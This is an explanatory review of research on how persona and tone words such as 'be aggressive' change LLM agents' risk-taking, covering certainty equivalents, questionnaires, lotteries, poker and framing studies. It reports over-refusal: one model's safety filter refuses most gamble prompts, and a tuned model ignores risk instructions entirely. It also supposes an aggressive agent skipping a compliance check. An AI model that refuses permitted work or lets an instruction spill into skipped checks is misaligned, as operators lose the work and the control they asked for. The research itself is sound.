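# How persona and tone instructions change the risk appetite of LLM agents

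## How risk-taking is defined and measured in a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a lot of text, that produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to take actions, such as placing trades, sending messages, running code or booking flights, often over many steps and with little supervision. The operator, meaning whoever deploys the agent, steers it mainly through the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before any user message. Many of an agent's choices have uncertain outcomes, so operators need a way to tell it how much risk to take, and they often do this with an adjective.

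An operator who writes "be aggressive" in a trading agent's system prompt could want larger bets, more bets of the usual size, faster decisions on less evidence, or weaker safeguards, such as a looser limit on losses or fewer requests for human approval. Retail investing has a convention for what the word means. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces a table from the broker Charles Schwab in which an "aggressive" portfolio holds 80% stocks, 15% bonds and 5% cash. On 1970–2014 data, it would have returned 10.0% a year, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. The "conservative" portfolio holds 30% stocks and would have returned 8.1% a year, with a maximum loss of 14.0%. Clients can use the table to see roughly what each label means, but a system prompt that says only "be aggressive" includes no such definition.

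### Instructions, appetite and tolerance

A tone instruction, such as "Be aggressive", describes a manner without naming a specific action. A persona tells the model who it is or what character it has. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) had models role-play "a young, aggressive trader who is comfortable with high risk for high rewards". A directive names the action wanted in the task. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used the directive "Flip as many cards as possible" for a card game.

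Prompts in experiments tend to mix these. The card-game prompt also tells the model to be bold and aggressive, which is a tone instruction. Wang and colleagues' five "aggressive" prompts are all personas, and one describes a venture capitalist who does not mind losing the entire principal. An experiment on "aggressive" prompts may therefore test much more than the effect of that word.

Risk managers use two terms for how much risk is wanted, "risk appetite" and "risk tolerance", and do not agree on the definition of either. Hillson (2012) complained in *How much risk is too much risk?* that "risk appetite" has no accepted definition and that people confuse it with risk attitude. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has ten wordings under *risk tolerance*, ranging from the level of risk an entity will assume for a desired result to the acceptable variance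 in performance. Its *Risk Appetite* entry has four, all about the broad amount of risk an organisation will accept in pursuit of its aims.

Both entries describe the wishes of a single party. An LLM agent adds a second party, so it is more useful to apply one term to each. Risk appetite is how much risk the agent takes on in its choices, and risk tolerance is how much risk the operator or user is willing to have taken on their behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues call the fit between the two risk alignment and distinguish two ways to seek it. In the first, the agent is a proxy for its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. In the second, the agent is an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developer has set or narrowly limited, and the user picks a tool that suits them. Putting an adjective in a system prompt is an attempt at the first approach, but it gives the agent very little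 information about the user's attitude.

### One gamble, worked through

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models the same small gamble many times: a 50% chance of 20 tokens (play money), otherwise nothing. Its expected value, the average payoff over many plays, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens.

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser values exactly as much as the gamble. Someone who chooses by expected value alone is risk-neutral, so their certainty equivalent is the gamble's expected value of 10 tokens. Someone with a certainty equivalent of 7 tokens is risk-averse and is willing to give up 3 tokens of expected value for certainty. This difference is the risk premium. A risk-seeking chooser has a certainty equivalent above 10 tokens and might turn down a sure 12.

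To find a model's certainty equivalent, Mikaelson and colleagues had it choose between a gamble and a sure amount. They tested eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times each. They then fitted a curve to the share of replies in which the model took the sure amount, and their estimate was the point where the curve crossed one half. The one-token steps limit the precision. A model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5, which they count as neutral.

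A premium's size relative to the expected value depends on the gamble's spread as well as the chooser's risk aversion. The premium of 3 tokens is 30% of the expected value here, but a gamble between 9 and 11 tokens could never produce a premium above 10%, however risk-averse the chooser is. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore divide the premium by the gamble's standard deviation when they compare gambles of different shapes. For the 20-token gamble, the standard deviation is 10, so the scaled premium is 0.3.

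Economists often go a step further and fit a utility function, a formula that turns payoffs into value. A common choice is constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets the curvature. At γ = 0 the function is a straight line and the chooser is risk-neutral; positive values mean risk aversion and negative values risk seeking. For a chooser with no other wealth who is indifferent at 7 tokens, the utility of 7 must equal the average utility of 20 and 0. The utility of nothing is zero as long as γ is below 1, and the factor 1/(1−γ) cancels, so:

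7^(1−γ) = 0.5 × 20^(1−γ)

(7/20)^(1−γ) = 0.5

1−γ = ln 0.5 / ln 0.35 ≈ 0.66

γ ≈ 0.34

"Relative" means that, with no other wealth, the certainty equivalent is a fixed share of the prize. With this γ, that share is 35%, whether the prize is 20 tokens or 2,000.

The estimate of γ depends heavily on the condition about other wealth. If the same chooser already holds 100 tokens and takes them into account, indifference at 7 implies a γ of about 6.9, because a risk of 20 tokens is now small relative to the total and only a very cautious chooser would give up 3 tokens to avoid it. A γ reported for a language model therefore means little unless the wealth assumption is reported too.

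Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak that Clatterbuck and colleagues set out, can also produce 7, without curvature. The chooser values every token equally but shrinks the probability of doing better than the worst case. Raising 0.5 to the power 1.51 gives 0.35, and 0.35 × 20 is 7. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep value and risk attitude separate, since a person who has little use for more money and a person who hates uncertainty can make identical choices for different reasons. One gamble cannot show whether an instruction has changed the value a model places on tokens or its attitude to risk.

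People's choices also depart from any fixed utility curve over money. Most take a sure $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums yields both choices, a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes such behaviour. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final amounts. They weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. They also give too much weight to small chances and extra weight to certainty. Wang and colleagues use the theory's standard values, which raise the size of each gain or loss to the power 0.88 and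 multiply losses by 2.25. With these values and unweighted probabilities, a person needs a possible win of about $251 to accept an even chance of losing $100. Because the reference point depends on how someone describes the options, a change of description alone can change a choice, which is called a framing effect.

### Questionnaires

Researchers measure risk-taking in language models with three kinds of instrument borrowed from the study of people. The easiest to use is the questionnaire. Grable and Lytton (1999), in *Financial risk tolerance revisited*, began with over 100 items from academic and trade publications and cut them to 13. Each answer scores from 1 to 4 points, with more points for riskier answers. The lowest possible total is 13, and the highest is 47 because some items have fewer than four answers. Kuzniak, Rabbani and colleagues (2015), in *The Grable and Lytton risk-tolerance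 scale*, found a mean score of 27.53 among 160,279 people who took the test online between 2007 and 2013. When Wang and colleagues apply the test to models, they class a score of 18 or less as "low" and 33 or more as "high".

In one item, set on a television game show, the respondent chooses between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. The expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000. The last answer earns the full 4 points for risk-taking, but a risk-neutral respondent would also choose it. A language model that only maximizes expected value would therefore get the full risk-taking score on this item.

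Other items assume the respondent has a personal life, such as one about how their best friend would describe them and another about a long-planned holiday after the loss of a job. A model has no friends or job, so it must answer as some imagined person, and a persona supplies one. A model in the role of an aggressive trader can give the answers such a trader would give, whether or not the role would change any of its trades. Even in people, questionnaire scores are only weakly related to behavior. Kuzniak and colleagues found good internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77), but the correlation between the score and the share of savings in equities was only 0.27, so the score accounts for about 7% of the variation in that share.

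The other common questionnaire is DOSPERT, the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they are to engage in each of 30 risky activities, which cover ethical, financial, health and safety, recreational and social matters. Its designers built it on the finding that people take different risks in different parts of life, so it is useful for checking whether an instruction about money also changes answers about health or ethics. Some change would be normal by human standards. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a German survey in which willingness to take risks correlated at about 0.5 across areas of life. DOSPERT shares the main weakness of the Grable-Lytton scale, which is that it records only what respondents expect they would do.

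### Lottery choices

In lottery tasks, the respondent chooses between options with stated payoffs and probabilities, as in the token gamble. The classic format is a ten-row price list by economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, option B pays $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the higher payoff rises from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the last. A risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows and B from the fifth, where B's expected payoff first exceeds A's. Risk-averse people switch later. Wang and colleagues instead generated random pairs of lotteries, including 10,000 pairs in which both lotteries had the same expected value. Because neither option in these pairs pays more on average, a consistent preference for the riskier or the safer one reflects the respondent's attitude to the spread of payoffs.

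The numbers make lotteries precise, but they invite some errors of their own:

- The choices are usually hypothetical. Holt and Laury's subjects were more risk-averse when they received the payoffs, and only then did higher stakes make them more cautious. Telling a model that its tokens matter does not quite reproduce a real payoff.
- Methods disagree. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people are far more risk-averse when selling lotteries than when buying them, and that even the ranking of people from cautious to bold changes with the method.
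- Even odds leave much out. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that their 50/50 gambles do not probe small chances of extreme outcomes, which may be the cases that matter most for safety.
- A fitted γ can describe nothing. When Wang and colleagues tried a wide range of utility functions on six small open models, the best fit predicted 93.88% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60.12% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where a coin would get about half.

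A model can also treat a lottery as an arithmetic problem, as many 2026 models do, so its answer may not predict its choices in tasks that don't state the odds.

### Behavioural tasks

In a behavioural task, the player decides how long to keep seeking rewards as the risk of a loss grows. The Columbia Card Task has 32 face-down cards, a known number of which are loss cards. Each gain card adds points, and a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. In the "hot" version, people turn over one card at a time and see the result, while in the "cold" version they choose the number of cards in advance. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money to a temporary bank. The player can stop and collect the money at any point, but loses it if the balloon bursts, which happens at an unknown moment. For human players, the score is the average number of pumps on balloons that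 did not burst.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave models both tasks in the commit-in-advance form. They read the probability the model assigned to each possible number instead of sampling a reply, then calculated the total probability that the model would choose more than half the deck or more than half the permitted pumps.

Suppose a 32-card board has one loss card, each gain card is worth 10 points, and the loss card wipes out the round's gains and deducts a further 100. A player who commits to k cards hits the loss card with probability k/32, so the expected score is (1 − k/32) × 10k − (k/32) × 100. It peaks at about 38 points with 11 cards and falls to 12.5 points with 20. An agent that follows the instruction "flip as many cards as possible" literally turns all 32 and is certain to lose 100 points. We can't infer the agent's attitude to uncertainty from this choice, because the outcome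 is certain and the agent is only following the instruction. The half-deck score is similarly limited, because it responds to any shift towards larger numbers, including one from a prompt that merely makes large numbers more likely, and it does not measure distance from risk-neutral play. Committing to a number once also differs greatly from the series of linked decisions, with feedback, that a trading agent makes.

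Psychologists have not settled which instrument best measures a person's real attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against hypothetical lotteries and view plain self-report more favourably, because in the German survey of about 22,000 people, a simple question about willingness to take risks predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large 2017 study in which questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with each other or with the questionnaires. The case for self-report is probably weaker for models, because a person can draw on years of their own conduct to answer such a question, while a model that has just received a persona has only the persona and its training.

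### The claim in four premises

The worry about telling an agent to "be aggressive" is that one vague word will make it take more risk than its operator wanted, including in situations the operator never considered. This worry depends on four premises, each of which could be false on its own. For example, the word might greatly change the agent's questionnaire scores without changing its trades, or it might change the trades by about as much as the operator wanted and affect nothing else.

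1. **The words change choices.** The same model, facing the same options, must choose differently with the instruction than without it. Any of the instruments can show this if nothing else in the prompt changes.
2. **The change exceeds what the operator meant.** Testing this requires a stated intention. If the operator wanted the certainty equivalent of the token gamble to rise from 7 to 9 and the word moved it to 13, the change was three times the intended one. That ratio is the instruction's gain: above 1 it overshoots, below 1 it undershoots.
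3. **The change shows in actions and not only in answers.** A questionnaire cannot establish this, and a hypothetical lottery does so only weakly. The evidence has to come from bets, trades or tool calls inside a task.
4. **The change reaches matters the words did not mention.** This is spillover. A trading agent told to be aggressive might also skip a compliance check or send a threatening message to a supplier. To detect it, an experimenter has to measure choices outside the instruction's subject as well as inside it.

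## The risk a model takes by default, and how framing moves it

An adjective in a system prompt shifts a model from its default risk appetite, so the result depends on that default. Suppose an operator wants a certainty equivalent of 9 tokens on the gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens. A model with a default of 7.5 has to move 1.5 tokens towards risk, while one with a default of 9.5 has to become slightly more cautious, so the same adjective can't suit both. Before measuring an instruction's effect, we need to know the model's default and roughly how much it shifts when nobody is trying to change it.

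Several things in a prompt can change how much risk a model takes. Framing describes the same options differently, as when "400 people will die for certain" replaces "200 people are saved for certain" in a case with 600 people at risk. A persona changes the description of who is choosing. Larger stakes or a different beneficiary change the decision itself, so a different choice may be reasonable. Prompts used in practice often combine these changes. For example, "You are a senior fund manager at a pension fund" sets a role, a beneficiary and a subject.

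### The default on a small gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the 20-token gamble on fifteen OpenAI models, covering five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in up to three sizes. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 gave up about a quarter of the expected value for certainty, but the test detected no such sacrifice by GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among the smaller models. GPT-4.1 mini scored 10.02, while GPT-5.4 nano, at 7.06, was more cautious than its GPT-4 predecessor. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within about half a token of risk-neutral.

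A reading of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral because of how these models handle ties. When the sure amount is 10 tokens, both options have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either. GPT-5.6 takes the sure amount, so its estimate falls midway between 9 and 10. A model with the same attitude to risk that took the gamble instead would have an estimate of 10.5.

The one-token steps also hide small differences. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version used in most of the later tests, runs from 9.02 to 9.98. A mildly risk-averse model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.1 would make the same choices as Sol. An instruction that lowered the true value from 9.9 to 9.1 would therefore appear to have no effect, while one that lowered it from 9.1 to 8.9 would appear to lower it by a whole token.

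### Incidental changes of wording

The same researchers then kept the gamble fixed and changed the prompt around it. They varied the answer format, the order of the options, and whether the model saw the eleven sure amounts together or one at a time. For the OpenAI series, they also compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning.

With four 2026 models, they then rewrote the text itself. They count 37 structural rewordings, though their appendix lists 31. These keep the information and change its form. For example, "50% chance" becomes "5 in 10 times", or the scenario is written in the style of a legal notice, a drill sergeant or a film noir. The 31 semantic versions are the original prompt and 30 others that each add a sentence that might sway a chooser with no firm preference. One says that most people choose the uncertain option, another that the user's poker group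 will see the answer, and another that it is a Tuesday.

The results are standard deviations and ranges in tokens, so a higher number means a less stable model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had a range of zero across both sets of rewordings, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a range below 0.01. Claude Opus 5 had a range of 0.86 across the structural rewordings and 0.91 across the semantic ones. Its estimate moved by 0.95 when the options swapped places and by 1.46 depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together. Its standard deviation across repeated runs of one prompt was 0.31, about nine times that of the next least stable model. Opus 5 is the least stable of the four by the paper's own measure, although the paper calls it "substantially more stable" than the others.

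The zeros are impressive, but they cover only the 80% of rewordings whose estimates varied least, so a few wordings with large effects could be missing. The rewordings also include no instruction to be bold or careful. They show that a model can be unaffected by a sentence about a poker group, but not that it would be unaffected by an instruction about its attitude.

### Why a model that calculates is hard to sway

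Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that models became both neutral and stable by computing the gamble's expected value. The result is 10 tokens whether the prompt is terse, apologetic or archaic, because rewording the question doesn't change the arithmetic. If a model instead relies on a general impression of the two options, its choice can shift more easily with the wording.

The older models were closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. But when they chose the option with the lower expected value, they tended to have calculated correctly and then followed the story instead. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 such choices. Most of the models, old and new, had stated an expected value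 in at least 93% of these replies, and the figure was rarely wrong. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 stated one much less often.

The scenario around a choice affects newer models less. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model's written reasoning may not show why it chose as it did, but the choices changed in the same direction, with the newer model departing from expected value less often in six of the seven families, all but GLM.

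Opus 5 fits the account as a model that calculates and then keeps deliberating. In one scenario, an AI system chooses what share of its decisions it may make without human review. Opus 5 calculated that a gamble with equal chances of 80% and 10% averaged 45%, but it took a guaranteed 14% instead, on the grounds that it should not maximize its own autonomy. Offered a guaranteed 34% in the same scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the same average and took the gamble.

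If calculation were the whole explanation, choices far from expected value should be unstable. The researchers tested this with scenarios in which models were risk-averse, which split into two groups. In one group, the bad outcome is just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and the model has to decide how much that matters. Rewording three of these scenarios moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the distance between the worst and best outcomes, which would be 3 to nearly 5 tokens on the 20-token gamble. In some scenarios, including one on agricultural policy, most of the movement came from adding one sentence of the form "your goal is to maximize X".

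In the other group, the bad outcome crosses a stated threshold and has a stated result, such as a bridge closing or a regulator seizing a bank. Choices in three matched scenarios of this kind were just as far from expected value, but rewording moved them by only 1% to 6% of that distance. This rules out the simple version of the account. Under the paper's revised account, a model is stable when the prompt leaves it with one governing rule, such as "maximize the average" or "never cross the threshold". Without such a rule, it decides anew in each reply, and a small change of wording can change the choice.

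The revision is plausible, but it rests on six purpose-built scenarios and could become circular. If stable choices are the only evidence that a model has a settled rule, the rule can't explain why the choices are stable. A better test would be to predict which prompts leave the rule open before measuring any choices. For an operator, the revision suggests that "be aggressive" will affect an open-ended judgement more than a gamble with stated odds. A model that calculates its choices may still respond to the phrase, because the phrase could give it a new rule.

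### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants imagined a disease threatening 600 people and chose between a programme that would save 200 of them for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most chose the certain programme. When the same programmes were described by how many people would die, most chose the gamble. In a 2023 study by Binz and Schulz, GPT-3 showed the same effect on classic scenarios like this one. Such findings led many people to expect human-like framing effects in language models generally.

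A late replication found a large effect in that generation of models. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested six mostly older models in November 2026 on an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They worded each scenario both as a gain and as a loss, so that a difference between topics could not be mistaken for an effect of wording. The models answered without a reasoning step. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the prompt described what would be saved, and 38% of the time when it described what would be lost. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 27 percentage points, and largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 79.

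Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap between the two wordings fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. GPT-4.1's improvement is hard to attribute to better information, because most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. A model could follow the cards to the safe answer under both wordings and still be just as sensitive to framing.

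Models that reason before answering seem not to have this bias. Ge and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Chandramouli and Gernand, compared 20 models on risky choices and found that framing affected the conversational models but not the reasoning ones. This fits slightly awkwardly with the idea that calculation protects a model from framing, because both programmes in the disease problem save 200 people on average, so expected value gives no reason to choose either. A reasoning model can still be consistent if it recognises that the two descriptions are equivalent and breaks the tie the same way each time, as GPT-5.6 does at 10 tokens.

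The framing effect persists when models give advice, which is harder to reduce to a calculation. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models high-stakes questions in which the same probability appeared as a chance of success or a chance of failure. The recommendation changed category in 32.4% of the matched sets. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than direct reversals. Restating the probabilities in a standard form reduced the effect substantially. This matters when testing an adjective, because an "aggressive" prompt that talks about upside and a "cautious" prompt that talks about losses differ in framing as well as in attitude.

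### Stakes, beneficiaries and consequences

Neutrality over 20 tokens doesn't guarantee neutrality over money. Mikaelson and colleagues offered six models even chances of winning half or one and a half times some amount, which they raised in steps from $10 to $10 million. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. The other four grew more cautious:

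| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The prompt stated the gamble's average payout, so the models didn't have to calculate it.

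If the chooser has no other wealth, constant relative risk aversion implies the same percentage premium at every scale, so no single γ fits this pattern. A 5% premium on this gamble corresponds to a γ of about 0.4, and a 15% premium to about 1.1. The cause is uncertain. The models may be copying people, who also become more cautious as real stakes rise, or training may have taught them to be more careful when more is at risk. Either way, an operator who tests "be aggressive" on a $1,000 account could see a different result on a $1 million account, even if the instruction shifts the model's risk appetite by the same amount on both.

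Prompt format also matters. In a separate set of bare gambles worth $4 to $200 on average, Llama 4 Maverick was clearly risk-averse, and more so as the amounts rose. The larger-stakes test prompted the model to accept or reject each sure amount and explain its reasoning. The label "risk-neutral" therefore describes Llama 4 Maverick under a particular prompt.

Several models also become more cautious when they choose for a person. In this test, they played the 20-token gamble for themselves, for a human whose preferences they had to estimate, or for another AI. Five of the nine models treated these beneficiaries differently. The table gives their certainty equivalents in tokens, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

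| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Kimi K3 and Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of the expected value when choosing on behalf of an unspecified person. That may be a fair guess at the person's preferences, since people are risk-averse on average. Telling either model that it is acting for a client therefore lowers its certainty equivalent noticeably, even without adjectives describing its persona or tone. GPT-5.6 Sol made no adjustment, so operators can't rely on it to infer a client's caution.

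The researchers next told the models that the tokens had consequences. A person's tokens converted to money at $10 each. An AI's tokens brought it extra computing power, or determined how strongly its future responses would be pushed towards helpful behaviour. Nobody handed out these rewards, and the researchers take no position on whether the models treated them as real. Of the 42 comparisons they could make, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards caution. Opus 5 became 0.5 to 1.2 tokens more cautious whenever the consequence fell on an AI. It was already cautious when the tokens were a person's, and money made no reliable difference there. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money for a person, with a shift of 0.67 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol again did not respond.

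GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 all became strongly risk-averse in one realistic scenario, choosing a fund for teachers' pensions. The risky fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for a decade, with equal probability, and the models often turned it down for a guaranteed return below the 7% average. A safe fund would need to return about 8% a year to match the risky fund's expected final value, which is 0.5 × 1.12^10 + 0.5 × 1.02^10, or about 2.16 times the starting sum. In their replies, the models cited a fund manager's duty to the teachers and the harm of a shortfall. Even a model that treats most scenarios as arithmetic can therefore follow a different rule in a field with strong professional norms, such as the one trading agents work in.

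Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. It refused every call in which it chose tokens for itself, even with no consequence attached, and 69% of those in which it chose for a person. On the same prompts, Opus 5 never refused in 17,750 calls. The paper describes these refusals as more extreme risk aversion, but refusing is not the same as choosing the sure amount, and the pattern looks more like a reaction to wording. In the scenario about an AI's autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reason. An operator may therefore get an agent that doesn't do the task at all, which a certainty equivalent can't measure.

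### Attitudes in tasks without stated odds

Most agents have to judge the odds for themselves. Two studies from July 2026 examined whether models have recognisable attitudes to risk in such tasks when the prompt contains no persona or adjective.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet on partly hidden cards. They recorded how often each model entered a hand, meaning that it voluntarily put in chips before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. When six copies of the same model played each other, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18% to 23%. These differences persisted over 30 sessions of 100 hands each.

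When the six models played one another, four kept roughly the same habits, while GPT-5.4 became more active and Gemini 3.1 Pro became even more cautious. GPT-5.4 won about 31% of hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 8%, compared with about 17% each when they played copies of themselves. These percentages measure hands won, not chips, so they do not show that aggressive play won more chips.

The models also reacted differently to higher stakes. Rong and colleagues raised the larger of the two forced bets from 10 chips to 200 across four levels, while each player still began with 1,000. The share of hands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by nearly 5 percentage points per level. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less, and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. When a single model started with fewer chips than its opponents, most models became more careful and did not gamble to catch up.

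GPT-5.4 was the boldest player. OpenAI's full-size models from just before and just after it, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, were both close to neutral on the token gamble. Being risk-neutral when the odds are stated evidently does not predict restrained play. But entering many hands does not necessarily show an appetite for risk, because a player that overrates weak cards will also enter many hands. Larger forced bets also change which hands are worth playing.

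In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a model's willingness to accept risk separately from its errors in judging risk. In their portfolio task, a model received noisy market signals, rated the market's risk from 0 to 100, and divided its money among assets of low, medium and high volatility. They built similar tasks about hospital triage and flying a drone in wind. For each model, they fitted a curve relating the risk it reported to the boldness of its decision, rated from 1 to 5. They used the curve's average height as the model's risk attitude, so two models that report the same risk but act differently get different scores.

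Six models and 100 people completed all three tasks. Five of the models kept the same order from cautious to bold in every task. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With all six models included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33. The stable order is encouraging but thin evidence of a general trait, because it covers only five models and depends on leaving out the one that didn't fit.

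Sun and colleagues also found that the models had a narrower range of attitudes than people. Six models will usually span a narrower range than 100 people, so this may be weak evidence about models in general. However, in the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (October 2026), a news article on a follow-up benchmark by the same group, the group's leader, Eric Jing Du, reports a big variation among models. Du's team also found that models' attitudes differed significantly before and after training on human feedback. When the team hid the models' names and asked people to rank the decision logs by riskiness, people often misjudged how risky the logs were. An operator may therefore add "be aggressive" to the instructions of an agent that is already bolder than they think.

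### Caution from alignment tuning

*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) measured the risk appetite of 50 models, many of them small and open, with five tasks that ranged from a direct question to an investment decision. When asked to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, models gave average answers between 0.0 and 8.11. Those that called themselves risk-loving also tended to choose riskier options in the other tasks. In the investment task, the ranking of models changed little when the stakes grew a hundredfold. This stable ranking is compatible with the growing premiums that Mikaelson and colleagues found, because models can keep their order while all of them become more cautious.

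Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They report that a 10% rise in a model's score on ethics questions reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%. The change was largest in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model with little earlier alignment training. In one task, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Each dollar staked earns 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67, or about 15 cents, on average, so a risk-neutral player would stake everything. The original model staked $5.65 on average, and the fully tuned one staked $1.05. The examples were mostly about matters such as refusing dangerous requests, so the training also changed behaviour it wasn't meant to change.

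Alignment training may not always make a model cautious. All commercial models in 2026 go through some form of it, yet GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are close to risk-neutral on small gambles. Ouyang and colleagues tuned five much older models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. Developers may now train for calculation as well as caution, or the effect may depend on which training examples they use.

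Ouyang and colleagues tested adjectives more directly in another experiment, telling versions of the Mistral model to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse before the same $10 bet. The original model staked $8.16, $7.16 and $1.78 respectively, while the version tuned on all three qualities staked nothing under any of the instructions. In the investment task, the tuned version scored 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61 out of 10, compared with 7.23, 4.32 and 3.56 for the original. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a lasting caution that prompts cannot easily override.

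The paper's figures support a narrower conclusion. On the $10 bet, the version tuned only for harmlessness staked $9.00, $4.39 and $0.10, so it responded to the instructions more strongly than the original did, and it staked more than the original when told to love risk. The fully tuned version staked less when told to love risk than when told nothing, which looks more like a fixed answer than a firm preference. Its score on a sentiment test had also fallen from 70% to 17%, which suggests that the tuning had damaged more than its appetite for risk.

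## How far words like "aggressive" and "cautious" move measured risk attitude

Words like "aggressive" clearly change a model's answers on questionnaires, often by most of the available range. Their effect on its choices in gambles is more mixed. In several 2024 models, personality adjectives either had no consistent effect on risk-taking or had the opposite of the effect they have in people.

### Three tones on a questionnaire

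Wang and colleagues gave the 13-item Grable-Lytton questionnaire to six small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used three prompt tones: "aggressive", "cautious" and a "direct" tone that didn't mention risk. They wrote five phrasings of each tone and ran each phrasing 20 times. The models had to answer every item with a single letter.

Scores run from 13 to 47, so a model that starts at 23 can rise by 24 points but fall by only 10. The last two columns of the table therefore give each shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction.

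| Model | Direct | Aggressive | Cautious | Share of room used, upwards | Share of room used, downwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 | 18% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 | 77% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 | 90% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.84 | 33.32 | 24.96 | 29% | 19% |
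| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.92 | 31.40 | 21.48 | 29% | 29% |

All six models' scores moved in the expected direction under both tones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score moved furthest, covering 90% of the distance between its direct score and the maximum. Its average of 44.60 means it gave the highest-scoring answer to nearly every item.

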